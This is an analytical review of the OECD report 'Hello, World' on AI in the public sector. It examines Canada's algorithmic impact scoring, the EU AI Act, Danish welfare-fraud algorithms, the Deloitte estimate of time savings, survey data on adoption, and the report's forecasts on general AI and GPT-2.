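The most detailed mechanism in *Hello, World* is Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which is a case study in the annex. The Canadian government developed the directive after pilots in which algorithms helped to sort visa applications from China and India. It published the directive in April 2019 and applied it to systems developed or bought after 1 April 2020. The drafters focused on what happens when a machine takes over a human decision rather than on the technology, so the directive covers rules-based systems as well as deep learning.

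A department fills in an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when it starts to design a system and again before launch. As of May 2026, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions measure risk and carry up to 169 points. Questions about data account for 55 of these points, questions about impact for 52, and questions about the algorithm for 15. Another 41 questions, worth 77 points, ask what the department has done to reduce the risks, for instance by consulting people or setting up an appeals process. A department that earns at least 80% of those 77 points deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four levels.

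The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attached these requirements to the levels:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Typical effects | Brief, reversible | Short-term, probably reversible | Ongoing, hard to reverse | Permanent, irreversible |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
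| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a description of the system | Notice and a description of the system |
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | A person | A person |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with checks on completion |
| Approval | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board (a cabinet committee) |

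At every level, departments also had to test data and models for bias before launch, monitor outcomes, and tell people how to challenge a decision. For low-impact systems, they could publish a general explanation of common results. For higher-impact systems, they had to include an explanation with any decision that refused someone a benefit.

This is far more concrete than the advice in chapter 4, but the scoring has weaknesses. A benefits system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which puts it in level III. If the department also earns 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, and the system drops to level II, where the 2023 rules allow it to decide claims without a person. Many of the mitigation questions are about whether procedures exist, which is easier to show than whether they work.

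The instructions for missing answers are worse. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments that don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for mitigation questions, where a low score earns no credit. But on risk questions, a department that knows little about its system can get a lower risk rating than one that has investigated it thoroughly.

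Departments assess themselves but must publish the results, so outsiders can at least look for doubtful answers. Berryhill and colleagues write that departments changed their behaviour before the directive took full effect, and that Germany and Mexico were adapting the questionnaire. Much of their account comes from interviews with Canadian officials, including a leader of the team that designed it.

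In 2019 the directive covered only systems that served the public. After a third review, the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* extended it in 2023 to internal services such as hiring. A fourth review led to the current version of June 2025. Departments now have to approve their published assessments on a schedule, as well as review and update them. The 2025 guide confirms that the rules protect federal employees and apply even when a system only gives an official a score or a summary. A Government of Canada (2024) guide excluded agents of Parliament, such as the Auditor General, but the 2025 guide does not list them as exempt.

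The directive still has large gaps. It does not bind the Canada Revenue Agency or the armed forces, and it exempts national security systems. It also leaves out systems from before April 2020 unless a department has significantly modified them.

### From guidelines to law in the EU

The annex also describes the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. The guidelines set seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental wellbeing, and accountability. They also included a list of questions to help developers apply these requirements. Some questions were practical, such as whether a system had a stop button and whether pressing it handed control to a person. Many began with "Did you consider", which a developer could truthfully answer yes to after very little thought.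 Unlike the Canadian questionnaire, the list attached no duties to the answers, and using it was voluntary.

The EU has since made some of these ideas binding in its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned certain uses of AI, including forms of social scoring that lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. It treats systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to judge who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Public bodies must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. People can demand an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them.

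As adopted, the Act set these high-risk rules to apply from 2 August 2026 and gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the 2026 date to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind.

### Denmark's welfare algorithms

The Danish example is a good test of the advice on bias. Chapter 3 describes the Danish government's plan to automate decisions on welfare payments, because an ageing population was making more claims than staff could handle. Berryhill and colleagues repeat the government's belief that this could produce decisions "free from human bias". Chapter 2 gives good reasons to doubt that, since people choose the data, which may record how officials treated earlier claimants.

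Later evidence concerns a related use, detecting benefit fraud. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (November 2024) examined the models of Udbetaling Danmark, the authority that pays out benefits, and concluded that they risked discriminating against people with disabilities, people on low incomes, migrants, refugees and marginalised racial groups. Amnesty was concerned about how the authority treated unusual households, unusual residency patterns and ties to other countries. Some of this information has an obvious use, because a benefit may depend on whether the claimant lives alone or in Denmark. But it can also single out immigrants even when the data has no field for ethnicity, much as college names singled out women at Amazon.

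Amnesty also suggested that the system amounted to the kind of social scoring that the AI Act prohibits. Hoosen (2024) reported for the South African station Radio Islam that the authority denied the accusations, saying its practices had a legal basis and were not social scoring. According to an editor's note in *How We Did It*, the Global Investigative Journalism Network's account of the investigation, the Danish authorities disputed specific findings.

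Amnesty's investigation took more than two years, but its evidence is limited. It examined four of about 60 algorithms and had to work with redacted data, according to Fortune (2024). It found a risk of discrimination. Measuring the harm would require knowing how many innocent people in each group the models had flagged, and how that compared with random checks on claimants. The findings also don't show whether automated award decisions, the subject of the 2019 plan, were biased, but they make it hard to assume that automation had removed bias from Danish welfare.

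Berryhill and colleagues had warned in Chapter 4 that using algorithms to find benefit fraud could create a punitive system, and that vulnerable people might struggle to get redress if it wrongly accused them. But their advice to keep a human in the loop would not have solved the problem, because the Danish models pick people for investigation and the harm can begin well before an official makes a final decision. Canada's rules come closer to addressing it, because they treat opening an investigation into someone's conduct as a decision in its own right.

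### Data, skills, contracts and the future

The rest of the chapter covers what a government needs to follow this advice. Agencies should have a data strategy and respect the GDPR's limits on reusing data collected for another purpose. Senior leaders need to know what AI can do, while the managers of a service need enough technical knowledge to question a supplier. Contracts should give the government access to source code for audits. Barcelona went further and required Vodafone to hand over machine-readable data every month. The chapter recommends longer-term relationships with suppliers but warns against long contracts that lock a government in. Officials can follow both pieces of advice only if they negotiate a way out at the start. The chapter also describes EUR 100 million for Finland's AuroraAI as an investment, although the programme's planners had only asked for the money.

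The section on anticipatory innovation, OPSI's term for exploring emerging issues before they shape a government's priorities, starts from the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to change when it is new and nobody knows its effects, and hard to change once they are clear. Berryhill and colleagues therefore advise governments to explore several possible futures, keep their options open and revise their strategies regularly. A closing framework summarizes the chapter in a one-page table with columns for the current situation, the objectives and the actions to take. The table works as a checklist for a first meeting, but governments are supposed to develop all the elements at the same time and the table doesn't rank them, so a small agency with dirty data and no data scientists would not learn what to do first.

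## How the report was received, and how its forecasts have held up

### Who cited it, and for what

EconPapers listed six citations of "Hello, World" on a page dated 19 March 2025. EconPapers is an index of economics papers, so it probably misses citations in public administration and computer science.

Two works from the Alan Turing Institute took very little from the report. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for civil servants, lists 25 uses of AI in the public sector and cites *Hello, World* for one of them, predicting passengers' long-term needs to help plan transport. It cites another OECD paper for the same example, and it uses its own definition of AI instead of the OECD's. *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (Bright, Enock and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 938 British staff in health, education,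 social care and the emergency services. It cites *Hello, World* for the argument that people relieved of paperwork may like their jobs more, which appears in brackets after the word "perhaps".

Neither group took a figure from the report, disputed it or tested its claims. They did have ties to it, since three people from the institute had contributed to *Hello, World* and the annex has a case study on the institute's public policy programme. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026), which covers a larger follow-up survey, cites a newer OECD report instead.

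Flood (2019) made two errors in covering the report for the trade press. In *OECD urges the global sector to start taking AI much more seriously*, published by Think Digital Partners, Flood wrote that the OECD had "polled" 36 governments. That figure, the report's best-known count, came from OPSI's tally of published and promised AI strategies, though Flood did keep the qualification that the governments "have, or plan" them. Flood also wrote that AI had picked out the best ideas from Belgian citizens, when the software had sorted the ideas by topic.

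### What the OECD kept and changed

The clearest traces of *Hello, World* are in the OECD's own later work. *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, a chapter of the OECD's September 2025 report *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, dates the organisation's work on AI in government to 2019. The OECD announced the 2025 report as the "first of its kind" to examine how governments use AI, although *Hello, World* had already done so with far fewer examples.

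The 2025 chapter repeats the report's quotation about the AI effect and applies it to how agencies report their use of AI. Officials suggested to the OECD that older systems had become so ordinary that agencies no longer report them as AI. If so, counts of government AI are too low, perhaps especially in tax administration, which has long used such systems.

OPSI's platform held about 30 AI projects in 2019, while by March 2025 a European Commission database listed nearly 1,500 uses of AI by governments in the EU, and another database listed about 700 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Many of the OECD's own 200 cases still rely on hand-written rules or established machine learning, so the report's long explanation of those methods is still useful.

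The biggest change is in the OECD's advice. *Hello, World* warned about risks but told governments there was "little room for spectators". The OECD still warns against waiting, but now also advises governments to start with uses that offer high benefits and low risks. Press headlines reflected the change. Flood's in 2019 was about the OECD urging governments to take AI more seriously, while the Global Government Forum's in 2025 was *OECD urges governments to take ‘high-benefit, low-risk’ approach to AI*. However, the new advice is hard to follow because most governments don't measure benefits and harms well enough to know which uses qualify.

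In its 2025 executive summary, the OECD also cites a new headline estimate, from the Alan Turing Institute, that AI could automate 84% of repetitive public service transactions in the UK and save 1,200 person-years of work annually. This estimate is much smaller than the one in *Hello, World* because it covers only routine transactions.

### Nearly one-third of public servants' time

Berryhill and colleagues write in the second sentence of their foreword that "in just a few years" it should be possible to free up nearly one-third of public servants' time. They don't give the source until 23 pages later. The abstract repeats the sentence, so many people may have read only that claim.

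That source is *How much time and money can AI save government?*, a 2017 study by Viechnicki and Eggers from Deloitte, a consultancy that sells AI services to governments. They studied the 2.07 million civilian employees of the US federal government and the 58,837 employees of one Midwestern state. They used US Department of Labor surveys, in which workers estimate how often they do each of 19,125 tasks, and converted the answers into hours. They then simulated how AI might change those hours within five to seven years, at three levels of investment.

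In the simulation, tasks stay the same on average if they belong to jobs that need social skills, creativity or the ability to handle objects in messy surroundings. Other tasks shrink, and the least important ones shrink most. Viechnicki and Eggers measure each cut against the average of the old and new hours, so a task that disappears altogether has fallen by "200%". In ordinary percentages, their assumptions and results are:

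| Investment | Assumed average cut in the least important tasks | Federal hours saved | State hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18% | 2.2% | 3.9% |
| Medium | 67% | 14.6% | 13.9% |
| High | 100% | 27.9% | 30.8% |

The "nearly one-third" figure comes from the last row. Viechnicki and Eggers call that row a ceiling, which governments could reach only with strong support for AI, and the middle row realistic. For the federal government, the ceiling amounts to 1.2 billion hours a year, the work of about 580,000 full-time employees.

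Berryhill and colleagues give the highest estimate of the staff time that could be saved without mentioning the investment it requires, and they apply results from two American workforces to public servants in general. They do keep the word "potential", and their timing is fair, since five to seven years from 2017 ended between 2022 and 2024. But they write that staff would move to "high-value work", while Viechnicki and Eggers left open whether governments would use the time to improve services or to employ fewer people. Deloitte was more careful in the Asian Productivity Organization's *Why governments are embracing digital labor*, where it gave a range of 4% to 30% and noted that all its data came from the United States.

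The ceiling is doubtful. Its benchmark is a US Army laboratory that automated the testing of silicon wafers and made it about 60 times faster, which few office jobs could match. In Deloitte's own data, the hours spent on tasks of below-average importance fell by only 1.3% between two surveys about seven years apart. Viechnicki and Eggers declined to extrapolate from past trends because AI was changing so fast. That was reasonable, but it means the result depends on the assumptions in the table.

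Bright and colleagues have since given the 30% figure yet another meaning, citing the Deloitte study as evidence that record-keeping and other routine administration take up as much as 30% of a typical civil servant's working time. In that study, Viechnicki and Eggers put documenting and recording at 10%, and 30% was the most time they thought AI could save.

Recent results from governments mostly concern single tasks. The OECD reports that a Korean system for drafting requests for proposals cut preparation time by 70%, and that a Brazilian system cut the time to process procurement audits from 400 days to eight. The 400 days probably included a lot of waiting, which takes no staff time. If a government matched the Korean result in all its documenting and recording, and that work took up 10% of its hours, it would save 7% of staff time, about half of what Deloitte called realistic.

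Staff are more optimistic. Employees of Britain's National Health Service told Bright and colleagues that AI could reduce their time on bureaucracy from almost 50% of the week to less than 30%, saving a full day, but they were guessing about the future. In the later survey, about 80% of those who had used generative AI said it made them more productive, but Esnaashari and colleagues had no independent measure of their work. Nearly a third of users, and more than half in South Africa, also said that AI had raised what was expected of them, so some of the time saved may go into a heavier workload.

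National statistics show no sign of a saving on this scale. Figures quoted by Esnaashari and colleagues show that productivity in British public services grew by 1.4% in 2023 and was still about 4% below its pre-pandemic level. If staff had done the same work in 30% fewer hours, their output per hour would have risen by 43%. The comparison is rough, because the pandemic disrupted services and few staff were using generative AI in 2023.

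None of this refutes a claim about AI's "potential", but an official who used the one-third figure in a business case would be budgeting for savings that the evidence does not support.

### Does government still trail business?

Berryhill and colleagues wrote that governments lagged behind companies in adopting AI but were trying to catch up quickly. They cited MMC Ventures, a London venture capital firm, for the lag. The firm had also found that 40% of European start-ups identified as AI companies made no significant use of AI, so adoption in business was hard to measure too.

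*Hello, World* also cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that machine learning might become fully productive in government within two to five years, or by 2024 at the latest. That was too optimistic. In September 2025 the OECD described many government AI efforts as still "in their infancy" and again said that government trails the private sector.

The survey by Esnaashari and colleagues can't show whether the gap has narrowed, because it did not include private companies. It covered 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries. The paper came out in November 2026, but the workers were surveyed in March 2025.

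| | South Africa | United States | EU (seven countries) | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 845 | 950 | 568 | 999 |
| Have used generative AI at work | 84% | 70% | 65% | 55% |
| Say their organisation has adopted AI | just over 50% | 32% | 19% | 36% |
| Aged under 30 | 52% | 19% | 41% | 12% |

These figures are not estimates for each region's whole public sector. Respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and its users are probably more comfortable with technology than most officials. The questionnaire was in English even in France and Poland, and the researchers did not weight the answers to match each country's workforce. The ranking of the regions may partly reflect age, since younger respondents used AI more and the South African sample was much younger than the British one.

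The apparent growth in Britain should be interpreted with similar caution. Esnaashari and colleagues compare the 55% with 22% in the 2023 survey. But the earlier survey measured current use in five fields, while the later one covered the whole public sector and appears to count people who had tried generative AI and stopped. Use has very likely risen, though perhaps by less than the difference between those figures.

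The gap between the second and third rows of the table is more informative, because the same people answered both questions. In every region, many more people had used generative AI than worked for an organisation that had adopted AI. *Hello, World* is mostly about official adoption, in which a government writes a strategy, chooses a problem, buys or builds a system and tests it. Much of the recent growth has come from employees who started using chatbots on their own initiative. A public body can therefore lag behind businesses in official AI projects while most of its staff use AI every day.

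This also limits the effect of official guidance. Only 8% of British respondents had heard of their government's framework for generative AI, even though it had been out for more than a year. Over half of all respondents wanted more guidance.

### General AI and the GPT-2 box

Berryhill and colleagues said general AI was still "in the realm of science fiction". They cited research in which many AI researchers saw a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at all tasks within about 45 years, or by about 2064 counting from the report's publication. They added that others thought it might never happen.

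Some leading researchers now expect general AI far sooner. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has for years given roughly even odds that "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) will arrive by 2028. That is a lower bar than outperforming people at everything, and Legg is one person at a company that builds such systems. Even so, "science fiction" is no longer a useful description of general AI for officials. The report's advice that governments study the risks of general AI in case it arrived has held up better.

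Berryhill and colleagues were more perceptive about language models. They devoted a box of about a page to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on about 40 gigabytes of web text and presented in February 2019. They wrote that this was 80 times the complete works of Shakespeare, but the ratio is nearer 8,000, because the complete works are only about five megabytes as plain text.

The error does not affect the forecast. Berryhill and colleagues suggested that policy makers would find such a system useful for summarising large volumes of text and answering questions about a collection of documents. Governments now use AI for both. According to the OECD, 15 of 36 member countries use generative AI to produce reports or summaries that inform decisions. Britain's Parlex searches and analyses what members of parliament have said, so that officials can prepare ministers and refine a policy before announcing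 it. The box also mentions software that suggests replies to emails. In the survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, over 70% of the public sector workers who use generative AI use it to write emails, making this its most common use.

Berryhill and colleagues warned in the same box that these systems could be unreliable and biased. GPT-2 repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and wrote about fires burning under water. Today's models are far better, but 45% of users in the survey still worried about accuracy. More than half of all respondents saw bias as a serious concern in their field.

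The box has less on what happens to information that officials type into a chatbot. Over 70% of respondents were worried about security and privacy, more than were worried about accuracy or bias. The box does discuss whether developers should publish their models, mainly as a choice between transparency and the risk of misuse, such as automated fake news. The OECD has since pointed out that models anyone can download have another advantage, because a government can run them on its own computers and keep control of its data.
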